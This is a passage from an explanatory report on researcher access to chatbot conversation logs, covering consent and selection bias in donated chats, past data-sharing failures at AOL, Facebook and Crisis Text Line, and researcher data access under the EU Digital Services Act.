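| Purpose is personalised advertising | −0.7 (could be chance) |
| Recipient is an insurance company | +0.3 (could be chance) |

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care about procedure and not about who gets the data. If so, clinicians can't expect people to trust a hospital more than an advertiser. But half the participants finished the entire survey, including all 30 scenarios, in under 18 minutes, and some may not have noticed which organisation each scenario named. The safeguards also changed the scores by only a few points.

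People who could choose the settings for sharing a conversation cared about its purpose. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 Swiss residents question a chatbot about upcoming ballots, then asked them to donate the anonymised conversation to train a public AI model. The donation was simulated, and 91.7% agreed. Of the 102 people who got a control panel with these settings, 67.6% limited the use to academic purposes and 68.6% wanted Swiss or EU storage. The panel did not measurably raise the donation rate, which was already close to the maximum.

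Far fewer people agree to hand over their own chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (University of Pennsylvania, 2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 established ChatGPT users (27%) completed an earlier study and donated their histories. These are probably nearly the same people as Sehgal's sample. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 237 of 1,131 adult Character.AI users surveyed (21%) shared their chats through a browser extension that let them redact text first. The Swiss result came from one short chat about ballots, so it is a poor guide to how many people would share years of private conversation. Some of the people who didn't donate, however, dropped out for reasons unrelated to privacy.

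Many people would also base their decision on a false belief about privacy law. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Participants wrongly believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected these chats as it protects what they tell a licensed therapist. They also valued emotional disclosures less than financial or location data, a pattern Kwesi and colleagues call "intangible vulnerability". A consent form for a donation study should therefore explain who can already read the chats and who else could read them after donation.

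Some users would rather share their chatbot conversations with strangers than with their own clinicians. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 35 of 42 Belgian psychology students who were or had been in treatment had not told their therapist about these conversations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, notes that patients who do mention a chatbot may not reveal what they typed. Recruiting through therapists could therefore miss the conversations researchers most need, unless donors know their therapists won't see what they share.

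### When consent is in doubt

Consent is valid only if a person has capacity, meaning they can understand the choice, weigh it and decide. Suicidal thoughts alone do not remove capacity. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* used interviews with patients at a Zurich psychiatric hospital who had current or past suicidal thoughts, and all of them gave written consent. The hospital excluded anyone with cognitive impairment caused by acute psychosis. The same rule in a chat-log study would exclude people who are currently delusional.

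A delusion can also be the reason someone wants to donate their transcripts. Two of the 19 people in Moore's study felt that they had to share their discoveries with the authorities or the media. Researchers could ask for consent after the person has recovered, or ask twice, some weeks apart, and read nothing until the person has agreed both times. Accepting terms and conditions during a crisis is a poor substitute for this kind of consent, although Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, relied on it when it shared data from its text conversations.

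Asking a parent for consent can harm a minor. *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety* describes conflicts between parents' responsibility, safeguarding duties and a teenager's need for privacy. A girl who has told a chatbot about abuse at home may need the abuser's permission to share the conversation, and asking for it could reveal that she confided in someone. Both studies of teenagers' logs required a parent's consent as well as the young person's agreement, so they probably missed such cases. US research rules let an ethics committee waive parental permission when it would not protect the child.

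*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* describes a looser arrangement, in which users aged 16 and 17 could consent for themselves to surveys about the chatbot and those aged 13 to 15 had to confirm online that a parent agreed. The ethics committee accepted this because the surveys were anonymous and low-risk, but full chat histories are not anonymous or low-risk.

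Other people described in the transcript have not consented to sharing it. A donor may describe her husband's drinking, her sister's abortion or a colleague's breakdown, and researchers cannot ask those people for consent without telling them what she wrote. Researchers can reduce the harm by replacing names with roles, keeping transcripts in an enclave and never publishing excerpts, but they would still be using the information without those people's consent.

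Donors may also change their minds. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, collected ChatGPT histories from 36 students and warned them that they could not have the files deleted later, because the team kept no record of whose was whose. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants could remove individual queries, and the researchers promised to delete everything from anyone who withdrew. Deletion requires a list that links names to files, and it cannot remove someone from results already published. The list carries the same risks as an enclave's key to its record codes, so a sensible compromise is for an independent party to hold it for, say, three months and then destroy it, and for the consent form to give the date.

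Consent can also cover more than donors expect. The Pennsylvania team later invited its 767 donors to a new study of whether online research workers use AI to do their tasks, and the study used 425 of the donated histories. The new consent form stated that researchers might connect participants' answers to "prior research records" but did not mention ChatGPT histories. The university's ethics board approved this, but people who had shared years of private conversation might reasonably have wanted a plainer warning.

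After a user dies, relatives may hold the only copy of a transcript. One participant in Moore's study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and the team accepted logs from families. US research rules define a human subject as a living person, so they do not require anyone's consent to study a dead user's chats. Researchers would naturally ask relatives, but relatives may be suing the company, or the transcript may describe them unkindly. The user may also have confided in a chatbot to keep something from the family, as Sophie Rottenberg kept her suicidal thoughts from hers. Companies could let users record in advance whether researchers may read their chats after they die.

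### Which way the bias runs

Zhang and colleagues' survey gives the best evidence of who donates, because it also covered the 894 people who kept their chats private. Compared with them, donors had lower well-being, were more often single, had used the service for longer and disclosed more about themselves. Recruitment rules can also favor heavy users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Donated samples therefore probably overrepresent distress and heavy use.

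Differences in who donates can greatly distort a published rate of harm. Suppose a chatbot has harmed 2% of its users, and 40% of the harmed users would donate their logs but only 20% of the others would. Of 10,000 users, 80 harmed and 1,960 unharmed people would donate, so 3.9% of donors would have been harmed, about twice the true rate. A study that recruits people because they report harm cannot estimate how common harm is among all users.

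Donated logs, however, probably overstate moderate distress and understate extreme distress. They seldom come from people who have died, are in hospital or are acutely psychotic, or from people who are ashamed of what they wrote. Some donors also delete their worst conversations before sharing the rest.

Selection can also distort the relationship between two traits. Suppose lonely people and heavy users are both more likely to donate their transcripts. The light users who donate would then be mostly lonely, so donors would show little difference in loneliness between light and heavy users. A real link between heavy use and loneliness would look weaker than it is, or disappear.

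The usual reply is that clinicians can learn how a harm unfolds without a representative sample. One transcript in which a chatbot encourages self-harm shows that its safeguards can fail, whoever donated it. The order of messages can suggest where the conversation went wrong, and researchers can test that idea on newer products. *DelusionEval* turned transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 677 test cases, and current chatbots still showed many of the same behaviours. Who donated the transcripts matters less in such a test, because every chatbot answers the same messages.

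The reply is sound, but it covers only harms that donors noticed and cannot show which features of a conversation are dangerous. Moore's team chose logs that showed delusions, so it is unsurprising that all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient. The team's labelling program is public, so researchers could apply its 28 labels to a paid panel's chat histories to find out how many unharmed users also treat the chatbot as sentient.

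## Failures in sharing social media and crisis-line data

Donated logs cannot show how common a harm is, so clinicians will still want records from the chatbot companies. AOL, Facebook and the helpline Crisis Text Line have all shared users' records with outsiders, and each either exposed people or broke a promise to them. Later projects at Facebook and Twitter mainly hurt researchers, who got their data late, got the wrong data or lost access to it.

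### AOL's search logs

On 4 August 2006, researchers at the internet company AOL posted about 20 million search queries on a public website for academics to use. The queries came from some 650,000 customers over three months. AOL's only safeguard was to replace each account name with a number. All of a person's searches carried the same number, so academics could follow individuals over time, as clinicians would like to do with chat logs.

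User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a nearby subdivision and for several people named Arnold. Five days after the release, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller Jr reported in *The New York Times* that these searches had led them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She had also looked up "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar". A reader might have guessed that she was ill, but she told the reporters that she often researched medical conditions for her friends.

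By then AOL had removed the file, apologised and admitted that it had not vetted the release properly. Its chief technology officer resigned, and in 2013 the company agreed to pay up to $5 million to settle a lawsuit by users. But people had copied the file before AOL took it down, and copies are still online.

A reviewer who spent an afternoon trying to identify a few of the users might have found Arnold before the reporters did. An enclave would have limited the number of readers and kept copies from circulating, but an approved reader could still have recognised her.

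### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 people installed it, many of them for a small payment. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, unless the friends had changed their settings. Facebook estimated that the app could have gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's private company passed data to the group behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted to predict voters' personalities and target them with advertising.

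Kogan collected the data by a route that Facebook offered to developers. Facebook's safeguard was a rule against selling the data or passing it on, but the app's own terms gave Kogan the right to sell it. Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told a British parliamentary committee in 2018 that the company had not read all of those terms.

*The Guardian* reported the transfer in December 2015. Facebook banned the app, asked the people holding the data to certify that they had deleted it, and accepted their certifications without checking. In March 2018, *The Observer* and *The New York Times* reported that copies still existed. Cambridge Analytica closed that May, and in July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion for misleading users about their control over their data.

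UK Biobank has had trouble getting institutions to confirm that they have deleted old data, and this case shows that even a confirmation can be false. It also shows why approval should cover one project at one institution rather than a person. Kogan had a university post, but the data went through his company, where the university's ethics committee had no control over it. After 2018, Facebook became much more cautious about sharing data with anyone, including academics who had done nothing wrong.

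### Crisis Text Line's academic programme

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose volunteers answer texts from people in crisis, 24 hours a day. Its conversations are more like chatbot logs than any other records in these cases, because they are private, typed and often about suicide. By January 2018, the volunteers had held more than 1.7 million conversations with about 846,000 people.

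*Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes an 18-month pilot in which Crisis Text Line opened its conversations to academics. Staff and an ethics committee of 15 academics and technology experts reviewed more than 100 applications and accepted 20. Each team needed approval from its university's ethics board, and both the university and the lead researcher had to sign the agreement. Staff removed names and addresses, blurred other revealing details (such as the name of a texter's university) and gave each team only the variables it needed for its question, for up to a year. Researchers worked in an enclave with output checking, which UK Biobank lacked, and staff read manuscripts before journal submission. Projects could not serve a profit-making venture.

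Crisis Text Line judged that the pilot had protected texters' confidentiality. Nobody outside the project seems to have tested that, but its design compares well with those of most of the health enclaves described earlier. But the pilot cost about $900,000, mostly paid by a charitable foundation, and running the system proved at least as expensive as building it. The first teams waited about nine months for data, and later ones about three. Their projects had no funding, so many researchers did the analysis at weekends, and none had published when Pisani and colleagues wrote their paper.

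Crisis Text Line then replaced open applications with a few trusted partners and a fellowship for academics who would work at its offices for three to six months, which was cheaper and more secure. Close partnerships also give the organisation more say over research questions and how findings reach the public. Pisani and colleagues consider this an advantage, but a clinician who wanted to study the helpline's mistakes would probably consider it a drawback.

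### The licence to Loris

While the academic programme was running, its web page promised that nobody would use the data commercially: "Never ever ever." *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (Reierson, 2024) describes what happened to that promise. Tim Reierson had volunteered for the helpline, so the transcripts include his words.

- By 29 July 2017, the promise had disappeared from the website.
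- On 3 August, Crisis Text Line told its ethics committee that the enclave would close at the end of September.
- On 16 November, Loris.ai came into being as a for-profit company, with the same chief executive as the helpline.
- On 10 January 2018, Loris received a licence to use the de-identified conversations. It used them to develop software for customer service staff.

The researcher danah boyd sat on the board that approved the arrangement. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), she explains that the helpline was short of money, and that technology companies sent it people in crisis but contributed little towards the cost. Insurers and others wanted to buy the data, and the board refused. Loris looked different to the board because it would teach people outside the helpline to calm tense conversations, and the helpline would own a significant share of it. The board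 gave Loris controlled access to scrubbed data, on much the same terms as the academics.

No one has reported that Loris or anybody else traced a texter, so as far as anyone knows, de-identification did not fail. People objected because a company was using messages sent to a suicide helpline to improve customer service.

Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. A member of the US Federal Communications Commission demanded that it stop, and it ended within three days. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line said it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. boyd wrote that she would have voted against creating Loris if she had known what she had since learned.

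In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, Trujillo (2025), the helpline's current chief executive, disputes part of the criticism. She says that the helpline never sold information that identified anyone and made no money from Loris, which did not exist until after the academic pilot had ended. Trujillo used to work for Omidyar Network, which invested in Loris, but says she never held shares in it. Reierson's dates don't contradict hers, because the promise disappeared from the website during the pilot and Loris was created afterwards. Neither says whether Loris received conversations from the period when the promise was still posted.

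Crisis Text Line also used its strict academic programme to defend its looser commercial deal. In *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, it cited the paper by Pisani and colleagues in support of its data practices. That paper covered only non-commercial research and didn't mention Loris, which had existed for 14 months when the paper came out. Megan Ranney, a member of the ethics committee, has said that the organisation did not tell the committee about Loris. Crisis Text Line also quoted praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group. According to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company*, the group replied that it had discussed only sharing data with academics.

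In December 2024, the journal published a *Correction* (2024) listing authors' ties to Crisis Text Line. Reierson said ten of the paper's 13 authors had not declared these ties, but Pisani rejected the word "undisclosed". In *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, the editor, Eysenbach (2025), found no reason to retract the paper. He thinks the helpline's main mistake was to rule out commercial sharing and then change course, assuming that people who accept research will also accept business use.

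Texters had agreed to this only in the sense that they were shown a link to the terms of service before each conversation. boyd writes that terms of service are not consent, and that she knew nobody in crisis would read them. She supported research anyway, because it could help the next person who wrote in. Many clinicians would make the same argument for reading chatbot logs. It is a good argument, but it depends on the data going only to research that could help later users.

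Crisis Text Line made its promise on a web page and could delete it whenever it liked. A chatbot company's promise to clinicians should instead be in a contract with a university or regulator that can enforce it in court. An outside committee should have to approve every transfer of the conversations, including commercial ones. Unlike Crisis Text Line's committee, it should not report to the company's own data staff. If the rules are later loosened, the change should apply only to conversations written after it takes effect.

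### Facebook's link dataset

In April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica reports, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced Social Science One, a scheme for sharing Facebook data with academics. Facebook would provide the data, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and academics would choose the projects. Facebook would have no say over who got access or what the researchers published.

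The first dataset was to show how many people viewed, clicked and shared each web link on Facebook. King and Persily expected to deliver it in about two months, but it took twenty. By August 2019, the 83 scholars chosen for funding had only part of the data they had been told to expect. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019) reported that some could not complete their research, and that the foundations recommended winding the project down if the rest of the data did not arrive by 30 September. The missing data did not arrive by then, and in December the European advisory committee of Social Science One complained of "eternal delays" and reported that the funders had begun to withdraw.

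The foundations' money made the researchers financially independent of Facebook, but it gave them no way of making Facebook deliver.

King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, blame the delay mainly on Facebook's reading of privacy law. The company sometimes argued that European law and its settlement with the FTC stopped researchers from analysing individual-level data, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine. They thought it was enough to publish totals for each link, vet the researchers and audit their work. Facebook accepted only differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures. King and Persily called it "a technological solution to a political problem". Facebook (2020) reported spending more than $11 million on the project and assigning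 more than 20 full-time staff to it.

The dataset finally came out in February 2020, with more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. King and his colleagues had developed statistical methods to correct for the noise. They said that with these methods, most analyses would be about as precise as analyses of a large sample of the full data, though researchers would not be able to see small groups.

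### Half the American users were missing

Researchers could allow for the noise because they knew how much had been added, but the data also contained an error that nobody had noticed. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (The New York Times, September 2021) revealed that the American figures covered only about half of Facebook's US users. The dataset left out anyone who hadn't engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their politics. Academics had been using the figures for about two years.

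Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error when he noticed that the figures didn't match Facebook's own public report on its most widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). He had also signed the December 2019 complaint, which warned that every finding depended on trusting the platforms' data and asked for independent auditors to verify that data.

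Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to “Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data”*, measured how much the error affected estimates of fake news's popularity. They had already shown that the dataset exaggerated this popularity because it covered only links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times. Fake news made up about 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in a representative panel of web users, compared with 10% in the flawed dataset and 7% in the corrected one. When they applied the same 100-share cut-off to the panel, they also got 7%.

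The mistake was probably honest, since it made Facebook look worse than it was. An audit should therefore cover all shared data, including figures that make the company that provided them look bad.

A chatbot company could easily make a similar mistake. Its research sample might exclude people who have opted out of model training, as Anthropic's did in METR's study, or chats that users have deleted. If people in crisis opt out or delete chats more often than others, the sample would underrepresent crises and the chatbot's worst replies. Researchers can correct for exclusions they know about, so a company should publish every rule it uses to leave out records, with the number of accounts and messages each rule removes. An outside auditor should be able to check those numbers on the company's systems.

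### Twitter and CrowdTangle

Researchers can also lose data they already use. From 2021, Twitter let approved academics download up to ten million posts a month for free, including old ones. It ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. *Wired* reported that the new packages for large users started at $42,000 a month. The British newspaper *i* reported that Twitter also told some academics to delete data they had already collected unless they paid. Anyone who deleted the data could no longer use it to check their published results.

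Facebook's owner, Meta, phased out its CrowdTangle tool more slowly. CrowdTangle let researchers and journalists search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and track their spread. In 2021, Meta broke up the tool's support team and stopped admitting new users, according to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024). It shut the tool down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to vetted researchers. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* reported that tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle but only several hundred had gained access to the library. An investigation described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* found that the library had fewer features than CrowdTangle in 11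 key areas. The library does fit Meta's privacy rules better, because users of its programming interface have to work in an enclave.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete the official research tools for Instagram and TikTok are. They set up artificial accounts, let the platforms recommend posts to them during the 2024 US and 2025 German election campaigns, and recorded everything the platforms sent. They then looked for the same posts, more than 4,000, through the research tools. Up to about half were missing. The tools also left out much of the data attached to each post. For one Instagram post, an ordinary browser received 236 items of data, but the programming interface of Instagram's research tool offered only 100 of them.

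Some of the missing posts may have disappeared before Bekavac and Mayer searched the tools, weeks or months after the accounts saw them. The accounts also followed mainly political content, and both companies have since changed what they share. Even so, this is a much better check than the one that exposed the error in Facebook's link data, because anyone can repeat it. Giglietto found that error when he happened to compare two documents.

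Clinical research is especially vulnerable to a sudden closure. A team studying how users fare three years after disclosing suicidal thoughts needs the company to cooperate for at least that long, and participants will have joined the study expecting it to produce results. The company should therefore commit to a fixed period of access. It could also deposit the approved study's data with an independent host, which would keep the data if the company changed its mind. The commitment needs an exception for security, since UK Biobank was right to close its platform when data leaked, but the host should decide when the exception applies.

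A British taskforce of researchers, regulators and funders has proposed a more permanent version of this. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a public body that would obtain data from platforms and pass it to researchers, so that access would no longer depend on private deals. In 2025, Parliament created powers to set up an access scheme for online safety research, but the body still needs funding and a technical design.

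### The 2020 election studies

Academics have come closest to experimenting on a platform's real users in a partnership with Facebook during the 2020 US election. Facebook (2020) promised not to restrict the questions the academics asked or the conclusions they reached. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, chose 15 more researchers, and none of them took money from the company. The team changed what volunteers saw, with their consent, for about three months. Some volunteers left Facebook or Instagram for a time. Others saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order, or stopped seeing posts reshared by friends.

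The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The changes to what people saw did not measurably reduce political polarisation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had been the project's independent observer, or rapporteur. He sat through about 350 online meetings, read drafts and interviewed people on both sides. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and ethical, but that the academics had "independence by permission" and that the project was not a model for others. He described his conditions for truly independent research in an interview for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

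| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The company is not the only funder | Meta paid for the study, though not for the academics' time |
| Researchers can use the raw data | Only Meta's staff could. The academics checked the code and watched analyses on a shared screen |
| Researchers can learn from insiders how the platform works | They learned a great deal, but probably only when they asked the right question |
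| Researchers decide which work comes first | Both sides agreed on the order, but Meta guided the choice |

Former employees had warned Wagner about the third point, saying that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another of the project's papers was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Clinicians who ask a chatbot company for "safety flags" could also miss data they need if the company stores it under another name. They would need a full list of the data the company holds before they write their questions.

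The order of publication also helped Meta. Its staff expected the experiments to show small effects and suggested finishing them first. This order had a practical reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse than data that researchers must first match with surveys. But when early headlines reported that Facebook was not the problem, at least 13 other papers were unfinished. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, claimed that the results supported the company's view of its effect on politics, and the journal *Science* objected to his interpretation.

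In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that, during the experiments, Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in people's feeds. The comparison group may therefore have seen a better algorithm than usual, which would make the algorithm look less harmful than it normally is. Chatbot companies also change their models and safety instructions often. A clinician comparing conversations from March and May needs a dated record of every such change, or she may attribute to users a change that the company caused.

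Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* complains that Meta did not repeat the arrangement for the 2024 election.

Refusing payment protected the academics from the obvious accusation that Meta had bought their findings, but Wagner points out that few researchers outside rich universities could afford to do the same. If clinicians are to study chatbots without working for the companies, somebody else has to pay them. The foundations behind Social Science One could pay researchers but could not obtain the data, while Meta could supply the data but funded the study itself. A compulsory fee on the companies, like the one that helps fund Sentinel, would solve both problems only if the same law also required them to hand over the data.

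### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks

Some social media content is public, so outsiders can partly check a platform's data. Bekavac and Mayer could audit Instagram because anyone with an account can see what it recommends. Researchers who distrust a platform's figures can have software collect public posts directly from its website. Nobody can collect another person's chatbot conversations this way, so an outsider who suspects that a chatbot company's data is incomplete has far less to compare it with.

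An auditor could get round this with test accounts. The auditor could open, for example, 50 accounts that varied in age, language and settings, write scripted conversations in them that met a study's criteria, and give the company the account names only after it had fixed the dataset. If the company's software wrongly left out 10% of eligible accounts, the chance that all 50 would appear in the dataset would be about 0.5%. The auditor could also check how the software had labelled each disclosure, and the company could then remove the test conversations. The company would have to know about the test, because Annamalai and colleagues used planted chats in the same way to attack Clio. Donors could also let researchers compare their exported histories with the company's copies.

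Facebook protected privacy in the link dataset by publishing figures only for web addresses that people had shared publicly more than 100 times, and a news article does not identify the people who read it. Chats cannot have this protection, because a conversation about an overdose happens once and comes from one person. For the same reason, no company could open chat logs to tens of thousands of people the way Meta opened CrowdTangle.

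Crisis Text Line's records are more like chatbot conversations than social media posts are, but a volunteer wrote one side of every conversation, and Reierson argues that volunteers are research subjects too. Because no person writes a chatbot's replies, clinicians could study them more freely than the user's messages, if the company removed any of the user's details that the chatbot had repeated.

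The difference also makes it harder to judge a company's motives. King and Persily thought that Facebook was too cautious about counts of clicks on public links. A chatbot company that refuses to share conversations about suicide has a much stronger privacy argument, but it can make the same argument when it only wants to avoid embarrassment. Someone outside the company has to decide whether the refusal is really about privacy. The EU's Digital Services Act gives that job to national authorities for the largest platforms.

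## Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to request data from large platforms. Before that, independent research on these platforms depended on close cooperation with the company or took place in a legal grey zone where researchers risked retaliation, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Article 40 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to supply data to researchers who study the harms their services may cause. ChatGPT joined this group of services on 31 August 2026, but by early December there was no sign that any researcher had obtained non-public data from any company under Article 40.

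### Public and non-public data

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two rights of access.

| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Anything the public can already see on the service | Data that only the company holds |
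| Who can ask | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Vetted researchers at a research organisation |
| Who receives the request | The company | A Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA |

Under both paragraphs, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need to study a systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a harm that a service could cause across society, and Article 34 lists the kinds that count.

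Paragraph 12 helps people who study social media posts, but chatbot conversations are private, so it would cover little more than the ones users have published themselves. Clinicians who want chat logs need to request them under paragraph 4.

Paragraph 4 could not work until the European Commission set out a procedure, which it did in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. The act came into force on 29 October 2025, 20 months after the rest of the DSA became fully applicable.

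### From the application to the data

Researchers apply through an online portal that the Commission runs. Each approval covers one project at one company. This avoids the weakness that Kogan exploited at Facebook, where his university post lent credibility to a private venture.

1. The researcher decides what to ask for. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, with suggestions for how researchers could access them. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers can ask for data that it leaves out.
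2. She sends the application to the coordinator in her own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. A home coordinator makes an initial assessment and passes the application on.
3. The coordinator in the company's country decides within 80 working days. It either sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets the dates and conditions of access, or tells the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
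4. The coordinator publishes a summary of the request on the portal, and the company provides the data. The company must also supply documentation such as codebooks and records of changes, which could give clinicians the dated history of model changes that they need.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on most of the large platforms, including ChatGPT, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

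Every member of the team must belong to a research organisation, which EU law defines broadly enough to include hospitals that do research. A psychiatrist in private practice could not apply alone. Applicants must also promise to publish their results free of charge and declare that they have no commercial interest relevant to the project. A psychiatrist who advises OpenAI for a fee probably has such an interest. It is less clear whether an expert witness paid by a family suing the company does, since the rule does not mention litigation.

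*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote on 16 September 2026 in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, listed the practical demands on researchers. They need a data management plan, an assessment of the risks to the people in the data, and security that meets international standards. They do not have to be based in the EU, but sending personal data outside it requires further legal safeguards.

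The coordinator sets the conditions of access, and the company can only suggest them. The coordinator may have the company send the data to the researchers, or may require a data enclave run by the company or a third party. An enclave's operator must limit copying and removal of data, give each researcher an individual account, keep logs and check that these controls work. Borrowing logins, as happened at UK Biobank, would have broken the rule on accounts. The delegated act doesn't list output checking among these duties, so a coordinator who approves a study of chat logs should write it into the request. The company cannot add its own restrictions afterwards, such as limits on the researchers' software.

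### When the company objects

A company can ask the coordinator to change a request only if it doesn't have the data, perhaps because users encrypted them, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. The company must propose an alternative that would still serve the purpose of the research. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns can change how a company provides the data but don't automatically justify a refusal.

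If the company disagrees with the coordinator's decision, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the decision stands. The researcher may join only if the coordinator invites her. Either side can also go to court at any stage.

These steps could add about four months to an application. In the table's example, a psychiatrist applies for ChatGPT data on 4 January 2027 and everyone uses all the time allowed.

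| Step | Time limit | Approximate end |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator decides | 80 working days | End of April 2027 |
| Company objects | 15 days | Mid-May |
| Coordinator answers | 15 days | End of May |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days | Early June |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days | Early July |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | End of August or early September |

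A lawsuit would take longer. The coordinator could also exceed the 80 days, which seems likely given the first year's record.

### No approvals in the first year

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated systems, was among the first to apply. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes its request to the German coordinator for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary above the results. AlgorithmWatch announced the request on the day the new rules took effect.

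Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most asked for social media data, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said in her keynote of 16 September that coordinators had not approved any applications.

However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written 12 days earlier, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to investigate Google. They probably mistook the application for its approval, since AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request. The German coordinator could assess that request but not grant it, because Google has its EU base in Ireland. Weller's institute advises applicants, so she was well placed to hear of an approval.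 Coordinators must also publish a summary of every request they send to a company, so an approval would be easy to notice, and none was publicly known by early December 2026.

The delay is longer than the usual limit of 80 working days. Counted from 29 October 2025, that period ended in about early March 2026. For an application that arrived on 19 May, it ended shortly before Weller's keynote. Coordinators must therefore have refused applications, extended the deadline or treated the applications as incomplete. Weller said that they examine each application closely and go through several rounds of questions with the researchers before considering approval. That care is reasonable when the data are sensitive, and the first cases will set precedents. But most clinical grants last only a few years, and a team could spend a year of that waiting.

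Weller also found the companies' data catalogues superficial, so researchers have to guess what a company records about its users before they can ask for it. GESIS planned a public monitor of the catalogues.

Many of the coordinators are still building up their work on access. MedDMO, a Mediterranean network of fact-checkers and media researchers, surveyed 14 of them, about half of the EU's total, between 3 June and 15 July 2026. MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026) describes the survey as exploratory and stresses that the law's daily operation depends on national resources and coordination. For a study of ChatGPT, the staffing of the Irish office matters more than the average of all the others. Slovenia's coordinator, AKOS, scheduled an event for 2 December 2026 to introduce researchers to the access route, more than a year after the route opened (Hunsky, *AKOS*, 2026).

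Researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot with the Commission and the coordinators reported significant barriers in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (December 2025), published before the first decisions were due. They recommend simpler procedures and public money for independent research infrastructure. The delegated act creates no fund or shared enclave for researchers.

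### The fine on X

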